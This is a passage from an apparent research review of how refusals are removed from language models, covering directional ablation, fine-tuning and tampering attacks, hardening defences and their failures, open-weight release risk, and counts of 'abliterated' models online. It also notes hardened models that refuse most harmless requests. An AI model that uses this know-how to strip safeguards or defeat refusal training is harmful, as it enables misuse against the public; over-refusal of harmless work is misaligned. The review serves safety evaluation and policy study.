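Ablation and fine-tuning probably test different properties. Ablation tests whether a model can still refuse without the deleted direction, while fine-tuning tests whether a short series of weight changes can make the model comply without breaking it. A model with three independent mechanisms for refusal might still comply after ten minutes of training, because training can weaken all three at once. Another model might have only one mechanism but be hard to fine-tune into compliance without damaging it.

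Each defence may instead teach the model only to pass the test its developers used. Results for Llama 3 8B make this plausible. Xie and colleagues trained separate versions of the model to withstand ablation, a harmful start to the answer, or both, then tried each attack on each version. The table gives the rate of harmful answers.

| Attack used in training | After ablation | After a harmful start |
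|---|---|---|
| Ablation only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Harmful start only | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Protection against one attack gave almost no protection against the other. This pattern alone fits either explanation, since losing a direction and starting an answer badly could test separate properties.

Varying the attack slightly can help distinguish the explanations. If ablation measures a real property that a defence has strengthened, the defence should also hold against other versions of ablation, whereas small changes should defeat a defence that has only learned to resist the particular attack it was tested on. DeepRefusal's results on Llama 2 7B are some evidence against the first explanation. The hardened model never gave a harmful answer when the deleted direction was computed from the original model, as it had been during training, but it did so 36.9% of the time when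 the direction was computed from the hardened model itself. The Llama 3 and Gemma versions, however, held up in both cases.

Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin certain answers with a harmless marker. A version that learned this under simulated ablation produced the marker in 0.55% of answers before real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. A version trained in the ordinary way produced it in 78.31% of answers before ablation and 0.14% afterwards. A behaviour can therefore survive ablation because the model learned it in the ablated state, without becoming more robust in general. Refusal might behave differently from an arbitrary marker, however, and Russinovich's training discouraged other changes to the unablated model.

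Other researchers have had much worse results with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with it and found an average harm score of 0.73 after standard ablation, only slightly below the undefended model's 0.80. The ReFAT model scored worse than the undefended one against three of the other four attacks. Xie and colleagues tested a version of their own method that, like ReFAT, recomputed the direction during training. Llama 3 8B trained this way gave harmful answers 75.8% of the time after ablation, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT on the same model.

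Neither comparison is an exact replication, because Yu and colleagues did not use Qwen2.5 and Xie and colleagues borrowed only one part of ReFAT. Each team was also promoting a rival defence. Still, a property that ReFAT had really strengthened should not vanish so easily when another team changes the model or training details.

Work on durability evaluations, which test how long a safeguard lasts under attack, supports the same conclusion. Young writes in a review of this work that small changes to an attack can reverse a claim of durability. Russinovich concludes that evaluators must derive each attack afresh from the defended model and state their assumptions about the attacker. He also cites work in which fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeated tamper-resistant models as a class. If that is right, TAR's place in the table is also doubtful, because the models that fail under ablation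 may not resist fine-tuning either.

A defence can also appear to work because it has broken the model. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, two hardened models would be among the most robust in the study if judged by harm score alone. One hardened version of Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.003, but it also refused 86% of harmless requests. A hardened Gemma 2 2B scored 0.007 but gave a direct answer only 17% of the time.

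Brugere and colleagues' own defence did resist several versions of ablation. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, leaving little difference between them for ablation to remove. On Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score was 0.05 after standard ablation and 0.17 after the automated search, and the model stayed useful. Resistance to ablation therefore need not be limited to one version of it. But the attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with the training data, and the team did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the finished model.

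On balance, the evidence suggests that most of these defences resist only the particular versions of ablation or fine-tuning they were tested against. The two methods may well measure different properties, but nobody can establish that from models whose resistance disappears under a slightly different version of the same method. To find out, someone would have to take a model that resists many versions of ablation and fine-tune it in many different ways.

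### Knowledge the model never acquired

All the models discussed so far could already do something harmful, and the defences were meant to stop people from bringing it out. O'Brien et al. (2025) instead studied filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Ablation can't bring out a procedure that the model never learned, so at most the ablated model will try to answer and get it wrong.

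Counting refusals can't detect this kind of protection, because a model can comply with every request and still be unable to give useful information on a subject. The version of SmolLM2 trained only on safe text refused much less often after ablation, but Agnihotri and colleagues recorded only whether it refused, not whether its answers contained anything dangerous.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b may be an example. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. After Russinovich removed the model's refusals, and before he added his own defence, he found fatal flaws in 45% of its answers about chemical and biological hazards, compared with 2% to 19% for the other seven models he tested. Filtering is only one possible cause. The model also uses just 3.6 billion parameters for each token, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation lowers the performance of some reasoning models,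 including this one, even on harmless tasks.

People can teach a model missing knowledge by fine-tuning or supply it in a prompt, but they first have to get that knowledge from somewhere. Russinovich's experiments with further training show how much the source matters. Training on the informative answers gave the defended and undefended models nearly the same share of correct details, about 38%. Training on the falsified answers lowered the undefended model's share from 53% to 16%. Fine-tuning can make a model answer questions on a subject without making its answers correct, and whoever trains it may be unable to tell whether they are.

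Filtering can't protect models that are already trained, and a filter may miss relevant text or leave enough general science for the model to work out some of what is missing. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but it isn't equivalent to filtering. Russinovich avoided it because other researchers had recovered knowledge that it was supposed to have erased.

The redundancy argument assumes that anyone with weight access can remove refusal with little effort. These results are consistent with that assumption for ordinary chat models, and there is not yet a strong reason to abandon it for hardened ones. But it doesn't extend to every safety property. If a model is safe because it lacks certain knowledge, an attacker has to add that knowledge, since deleting or retraining a refusal won't supply it. The effort this takes depends on how hard the information is to find and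 check, which weight access doesn't change.

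## What an easier removal method changes for open models

Directional ablation could have changed who removes refusals and how often, even if it taught researchers nothing about safety training. Arditi and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the method would not substantially change the risk of releasing models openly. This is a prediction about what people do, so experiments on models can't settle it.

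### Marginal risk and its baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that only repeats dangerous information from Wikipedia adds almost nothing to the risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

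"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that analysts identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and defences that would exist without open models, show how much risk open models add (the marginal risk), consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state their assumptions. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It also found that the marginal risk depended on the kind of misuse. In early 2024, it judged this risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, citing documented harm.

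For ablation, the baseline has to include fine-tuning. Let R₀ be the risk if a developer keeps a model closed, R₁ the risk if it releases the weights and people can remove refusals only by older methods such as fine-tuning, and R₂ the risk if they can also use ablation. The marginal risk of releasing the model is R₂ − R₀, and the marginal risk of ablation is R₂ − R₁. Evidence that ablated models are dangerous suggests that R₂ is high, but R₂ − R₁ could still be close to zero.

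R₂ − R₁ depends on how many people wanted a model without refusals but were unable or unwilling to fine-tune one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made models and tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on one machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, whose computing power rivals a model developer's. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has an interest in the rules for them.

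Skilled developers and the two groups above them could already remove refusals, so ablation can make much difference only to ordinary users. Even ordinary users did not need ablation if someone else fine-tuned a model and shared it, as Tse and colleagues also describe.

### What ablation saves

In 2024, ablating a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5 and fine-tuning one cost similarly little, so money was not the main saving. The price can be much higher for the largest open models. The Japanese trade-press article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (ITmedia) reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to ablate GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in 2026. That computation was worth about $4,400, almost 900 times the 2024 figure. Most of the time probably went on searching for a good edit, since computing two averages and editing some matrices should take far less. Without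 a figure for fine-tuning the same model, it is unclear which method would have been cheaper.

Ablation saves more on data and skill. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs no harmful answers to train on, although Tse and colleagues cite research suggesting that these are now easy to obtain. Free software also automates ablation. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times in May 2026, describes how journalists used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News the same month, that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist and now takes a $400 laptop. His company sells safety evaluations, and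 a laptop at that price can run only fairly small models, but it has plainly become easier to remove safeguards.

Some of this saving comes from the software rather than ablation itself, since someone could automate fine-tuning too. But ablation is easier to automate because it needs less data and memory.

Directional ablation saves little time on any one model, since fine-tuning can take only minutes once the examples are ready. The developer of the tool the Financial Times tried said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. With fine-tuning alone, a modified copy might have taken a few days to appear.

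### How many people use it

Most of the available counts come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the most recent count.

| Date | Count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
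| May 2026 | Over 3,500 models from one free tool, with 13 million downloads, by its developer's own count | The Irish Times |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 models on Hugging Face with a label such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | Stokel-Walker |

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, though part of the increase may reflect the site's growth. The July figure isn't evidence of further growth, because it also includes models with other labels. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on the site outnumber models with safeguards removed in other ways.

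Nanda later wrote that he had been wrong about demand. He had thought it was clearly fine to publish the paper because anyone who really cared would fine-tune a model. He now guesses that ablation spread because it was easier and cheaper, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. But he still thinks open models without refusals would have been available anyway, since one person who cares enough can supply everybody else. He hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile open models' safeguards are, and thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether that changed anything.

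The NCITE finding fits both parts of this judgement. People clearly prefer ablation, but other methods also supply modified models, though fewer. Thousands of models, including small and obscure ones, now have a version that doesn't refuse, probably because of ablation. But many of these versions must be near duplicates, which add little for someone who only wants one capable model that complies.

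### What the counts leave out

Thirteen million downloads of 3,500 models is an average of about 3,700 per model. The number of users may be lower, because one person may try several versions of a model and an automated system may download the same file many times.

The counts also don't measure harm. People run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask, so the evidence of misuse is anecdotal. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, but doesn't explain how anyone had removed the model's safeguards. It also mentions harmless uses, including cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

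The counts also don't show what users would have done without ablation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use ablated models and 10,000 of them (1%) intend serious harm. If 95% of that group would have done equally well with a fine-tuned model, a carefully worded prompt or a search engine, ablation makes a difference to 500 people. If the share is only 50%, it makes a difference to 5,000. No published count helps establish which share is closer to the truth, or how many of these people got an answer good enough to act on.

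The prediction from 2024 has therefore not been disproved, mostly because nobody has been able to test it. The figures do refute the assumption that people who wanted a model without refusals would simply fine-tune one. They also make it likely that more unskilled people now have such a model. Nobody knows whether this has led to substantially more harm.

### Measuring a model with its refusals removed

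If people can remove a model's refusals by some method, a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know what it can do without them, whichever method is easiest. The developer doesn't have to settle whether directional ablation reveals anything beyond what weight access already allows.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers. The first, a, is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The second, c, is the share of openly dangerous questions the model does not refuse. The safety gap is the amount by which a × c rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

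The team measured the gap in Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed refusals by ablation and by fine-tuning on harmful examples. It also fine-tuned some copies on harmless examples to see whether this would weaken refusal by accident.

The original Llama 3 models typically complied with under 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often than the others. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives these two models scores of 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance, but 0.03 and 0.04 at 5%. A developer who tests only the original versions would therefore conclude that the largest model is barely more dangerous than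 the smallest.

The measure is crude, partly because it gives credit for guessing. Each question has four options, so random answers are right 25% of the time and score 0.24 at 95% compliance. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, with (a − 0.25)/0.75, gives 0.40 for the smallest Llama model and 0.80 for the largest, so the gap grows faster with size than it does in the team's own scores. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may also exaggerate the danger at every size, because a model that answers harmless questions correctly may do worse on dangerous ones.

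When another model judged answers to harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in the larger models. The ablated models scored about the same as the originals. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B. The toolkit can tune the training settings automatically, so careless fine-tuning is a less likely explanation for the lower scores. But a small set of examples may still have taught the models a style that the judge scored lower.

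Ablation was not always the easier method. The team could not ablate the 405-billion-parameter model on its eight GPUs, but could fine-tune a compressed version. Ablation can also weaken reasoning models, so tests of an ablated model can understate the danger. A careful assessor would try both methods and judge the danger by the more capable version.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing refusals shows only what a model can already do, but a determined attacker might also train it to do more. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities at OpenAI before it released gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

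They first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They then trained it further in biology with a web browser and in cybersecurity with a computer terminal.

Refusals had hidden much of the model's ability in biology. The released model scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline on that test but still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small because, on most of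 the tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training.

The released model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on the hardest contest problems slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

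The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same training. However, gpt-oss's absolute results may be too low, since the training sets were small and the tools simple. OpenAI also had a product to release, so outside evidence is useful. In tests OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

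Ablation could have replaced only the first stage of this work, because it can't show how much more an attacker could teach the model.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each of ten open releases scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best open model before it, each adds little, but the tenth scores 30 points above the starting level. A developer therefore has to ask whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms, as well as whether it is more dangerous than earlier open models.

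### GLM-5.3

The nearest successor to OpenAI's study is *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested Z.ai's model for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, after the model's release. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available only to selected cyber defenders because it could build complete attacks by itself.

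ITmedia reports that on a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. ITmedia also reports that ablation cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate to between 2% and 12% on three sets of harmful requests. The model's science results did not change, and some of its cyber scores fell by only a few per cent.

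GLM-5.3's refusals were not very firm before ablation. In Anthropic's simulated misuse tests, simple techniques that did not change the weights worked 64% and 92% of the time, and the ablated version complied every time. The tests used different conditions, so these rates are not exactly comparable, but ablation evidently added less to GLM-5.3 than it would to a model whose refusals hold up against such techniques.

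Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people think an open competitor's safeguards are weak. But its claims about GLM-5.3's abilities have independent support. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest government estimate of how far open models trail closed ones covers only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI had fewer long simulations and considers them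 weaker evidence.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. If Anthropic's figures are right, open models repeated the jump at roughly the pace AISI had measured.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Once an open model is released, ablation makes an unsafeguarded copy available only hours or days sooner, which is little compared with a gap of several months.

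### The case for releasing weights

Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with spreading decisions about acceptable behaviour beyond a few companies, encouraging competition and innovation, and making research and outside scrutiny easier. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone else. AISI adds that a provider can't change or withdraw an open model that people depend on. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that cyber defenders also benefit from GLM-5.3.

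Outsiders could do hardly any research on refusal directions without open weights, and some of the work of AISI's transparency team also depends on open models. Weights are not enough for every kind of study, however. To trace where a bias came from, for instance, researchers also need the training data, which developers of open models often do not release.

Marginal risk alone doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework includes no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

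### Policy on open and modified models

AISI says that releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, but it does not argue against open release in general. It recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, since none guarantees safety. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, recommends clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations for open models.

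The voluntary framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai explicitly covers modified copies. Under it, a developer should release a model without restrictions only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards, and suspend it if the model crosses a red line. Since this standard already assumes a capable attacker, an easier removal method should hardly change which category a model falls into. It matters more to another part of the framework, which covers how many kinds of people could misuse the model.

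Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of good practice. The delay gave a few defenders a head start, but once the weights are published, the public has the same weights it would have had after an immediate release.

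Once modified copies exist, hosting sites decide whether to carry them. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyber work, while similar models stayed up. Andy Arditi told him he felt "a bit torn" about the question.

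Takedowns mainly affect ordinary users, who depend on modified models that others have made. If fine-tuning were still the only way to modify a model, takedowns would leave many of these users without a modified model. Automated ablation makes takedowns less effective, because a user who can't find a modified model can now make one, at least if the original is small enough to run at home.

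## What the result implies for closed models

Hosting sites and automated editing tools matter only for models that people can download. Arditi and colleagues did not claim that their findings extend to closed models, but they may. Developers train closed models by similar methods, so these models probably represent refusal in a similar way, and anyone who held their weights could therefore remove it just as easily. This inference is plausible, but each step could fail, and the later steps have less support.

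### Similar training

Google makes both the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini models, and OpenAI also makes both kinds. It would be surprising if either company taught refusal in two unrelated ways. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, but the company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) confirms that they learn to refuse harmful requests during safety fine-tuning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current techniques for training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough, so Gemini probably doesn't have a much more robust kind of refusal training.

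But similar training doesn't guarantee a similar response to ablation. The two releases of the open OLMo model that Young tested responded very differently to the same edit. A closed model could easily differ from the 13 models of 2024 by more than those two releases differ from each other. Many leading closed models also reason before they answer, and ablation was less reliable on the open reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

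### Refusal inside Claude and Gemini

The most detailed evidence about how a closed model represents refusal comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Biology* trained a second network to re-express the model's activations as combinations of features, which are learned patterns that are each active on some kinds of text and add their own vectors to the activations. This made it possible to trace which features had led to a given word.

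In one example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, although it will advertise either product alone. The team traced this refusal and got around it by removing key features, so people inside a company have suppressed a refusal in a closed model by changing its activations. But they did this for one prompt, using features they found by studying it, whereas the 2024 experiments used one direction per model for every request.

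The team also examined 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced Claude's refusals. These fell loosely into groups, which Transformer Circuits Thread presents as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test. The finding doesn't rule out a single refusal direction, because dozens of features could all contribute to one direction. Testing this would require deleting one direction and counting refusals across many requests.

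The article also suggests that the refusal directions from earlier work may represent harm in general rather than the decision to refuse. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that open models have separate directions for the two. The article's other explanation is that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the open models, so researchers have to intervene at an earlier stage to suppress its refusals. If so, the direction that works on open models might work less well on Claude, and results from open models could not be assumed to hold for closed ones.

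Refusal seems to arise in more similar ways in the two kinds of model. When the team trained its features only on pretraining text, it found very few refusal features. The team suggests that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general response to harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues' findings on base models are consistent with this.

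Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to a test on a whole set of prompts in *Circuits Updates*, another Anthropic publication, though they present their results as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each with two possible answers. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. But a feature associated with correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model had not lost the information.

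Another feature is active when Claude declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Pushing the activations against this feature restored accuracy to 93%. Intervening on a single learned feature therefore undid most of a safety behaviour in a closed model, much as ablation does in open ones. However, the behaviour was withholding a quiz answer, which differs from refusing to write something harmful. Pushing against a feature can also be a stronger intervention than deleting it.

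The team had less success with a feature for detecting harm. Suppressing it on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, although adding it to the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. One explanation they give is that the model assesses harm across many layers but responds to it through one feature. Such a bottleneck would make successful ablation hard to interpret. The base model answered every question correctly despite the stated intent, so later training must have brought out the withholding, though parts of the mechanism may predate it.

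The published evidence on Gemini concerns detection. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages the dot product wᵀx over all the tokens in a request, where w is a learned direction and x an activation. Ablation sets a dot product of this form to zero. The team did not remove the direction, so the result shows that Gemini's activations contain information about harm, but not whether refusal depends on it. Many of the better probes were also non-linear.

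No one appears to have published a test of directional ablation on a frontier closed model that reports the share of harmful requests it refuses before and after the deletion. An isolated result could have gone unnoticed in one of the companies' long technical documents. The studies of Claude make it more likely that the 2024 finding would carry over in some form, but they used a small model that was no longer new in 2026, and they don't show whether deleting one direction would be enough.

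### Restricted access and depth

Outsiders can't ablate a closed model whether its safety training is deep or shallow. Their failure to do so is equally likely in either case, so it isn't evidence that closed models have deeper safety training. Developers could run the test themselves, but a company that found its model's refusals easy to remove would have little reason to announce it. Closed weights can protect a model very effectively by keeping people away from its parameters and activations, but they would protect a model with easily removed refusals just as well.

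### Fine-tuning services and stolen weights

The best evidence that people can remove a closed model's refusals comes from fine-tuning. Zhan et al. (2023) reported that customers could remove GPT-4's protections through fine-tuning, and Qi et al. (2023) had found much the same for GPT-3.5 with only a few examples. Fine-tuning customers have less control than someone who holds the weights, because the provider runs the training. Anyone who held the weights of those two models could therefore have removed their refusals too. Ablation might not have worked, however, because it is a much more limited change.

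These results are dated because the models are old and providers can screen the examples that customers submit. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* noted in 2026 that the fine-tuning route still exists in general. A particular model's exposure depends on whether its developer offers fine-tuning, how the developer checks the data, and whether it tests the modified model before letting the customer use it. The developer can also filter the modified model's answers and shut it down. Ablation matters little here because an ordinary fine-tuning service lets customers supply examples but not read or overwrite activations.

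Nevo et al. (2024), in a RAND report on securing model weights, treat theft as a serious threat to frontier models. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that a person who downloads an open model can do, without the provider's filters. But a group able to steal a frontier model and run it on suitable hardware could almost certainly fine-tune it, so ablation would add little. Ablation would matter more if the thief posted the weights publicly, because people who couldn't have fine-tuned the model might use an automated tool to ablate it.

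### What ablation implies for people who can only send prompts

Almost everyone who uses a closed model can only send it text. We can learn something from ablation about these users' chances of getting past a refusal only if successful prompts act on the same part of the model that ablation changes.

Arditi and colleagues looked at one such case in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, that stops a model from refusing when someone adds it to a harmful request. The team took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction.

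The similarity was high for the plain requests. It dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix but stayed high with random suffixes, so extra text alone doesn't cause the drop. Eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the request. With the adversarial suffix present, they drew mostly on the suffix, and their contribution fell sharply.

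Deleting the refusal direction stops this model from refusing, so the suffix could well work by suppressing that direction. Zou et al. (2023) found that adversarial suffixes have little effect on a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if the suffix leaves the recognition of harm in place and suppresses only the later signal to refuse, which would fit the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. But this evidence comes from one suffix on one small open model, and other prompts may work quite differently. Arditi and colleagues say that it is not a full explanation, and they consider it unclear whether suffixes developed on open models work on closed ones.

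Their HarmBench results allow a rough check of whether ablation and prompt attacks succeed on the same models. The table compares ablation with the most successful prompt attack they included, which tailors its text to each request. Every model ran with its default system prompt.

| Model | Complied after ablation | Complied after tailored prompt attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 34.5% |
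| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 83.5% |

Both methods did far better on Qwen than on Llama 2, but two families are little more than two data points. The pattern doesn't hold within Llama 2, where the 70B model resisted ablation best and the prompt attack worst. The Llama 2 ablation figures also depend heavily on the system prompt. Nobody could use numbers like these to predict how a closed model would respond to prompts.

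### Tampering as a test of unseen prompt attacks

In a larger study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked this question about other ways of altering a model. They point out that nobody can try every prompt, so the worst behaviour testers find by prompting is only a lower limit on the worst the model can produce. They wanted to know whether tampering with weights or activations could help testers estimate what they had missed, including in models that the public can reach only through an API.

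In their main experiments, they applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress hazardous biological knowledge and saved eight versions from each. With one model that another team had released, this gave them 65 models. They attacked every model in 11 ways and measured how far its accuracy recovered on a multiple-choice biology test. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The six tampering attacks were:

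- adding an optimised disturbance to the embeddings;
- adding one to the activations inside the model;
- pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero;
- fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text;
- fine-tuning with LoRA on biology papers;
- full fine-tuning on biology papers.

Directional ablation was not among them. Disturbing the internal activations is the nearest equivalent, but it adds a vector found by optimisation instead of deleting a direction.

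The table gives accuracy for the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25%. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the model's longer answers.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
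| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting trains the model to send hazardous topics to unrelated activations, and how well it works depends on the attacker's access. Prompt attacks recovered only two points of accuracy, but tampering with the same weights recovered 40, so the method would look excellent in a closed model and offer little protection in an open one. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) withstood tampering best, but the model could barely write fluent answers. Very short fine-tuning runs defeated every method that left the model useful.

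Che and colleagues then checked whether tampering predicted the success of prompt attacks across the 65 models, giving more weight to models on which unlearning had worked well. Pruning, harmless fine-tuning, and disturbing the embeddings or activations all tended to succeed on the same models as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched this pattern less closely but was usually stronger than the prompt attacks. The better of the two attacks of this kind matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

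AISI supplied a more demanding test, a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly correlated with its success, so they were the best predictors in the study. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it tends to overestimate how vulnerable a model is to prompts. The paper's introduction describes this as an overestimate of robustness, but the results clearly show the opposite.

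The average success of prompt attacks is easiest to predict from other prompt attacks, because the prompt attacks resembled one another closely, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks did help predict the most successful prompt attack. When the team used four attacks to make that prediction, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The share of the variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%.

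These correlations rest on less evidence than 65 independent models would provide. All the models derive from Llama 3 8B, and most come from the same training run as seven others, saved at different stages. Che and colleagues warn that the data points are not independent and decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. Tampering results on one biology test also poorly predicted results on another that AISI had designed.

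The team repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B that differed in their refusal training, which is closer to the question about ablation. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the prompt attacks, though a real one could easily go undetected with only nine models. Fine-tuning again matched or beat the best of these prompt attacks on eight of the nine, and the exception had already been trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning generally did not match Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, although tampering success did correlate with Cascade's. Fine-tuning therefore isn't a strict upper limit on what prompts can do.

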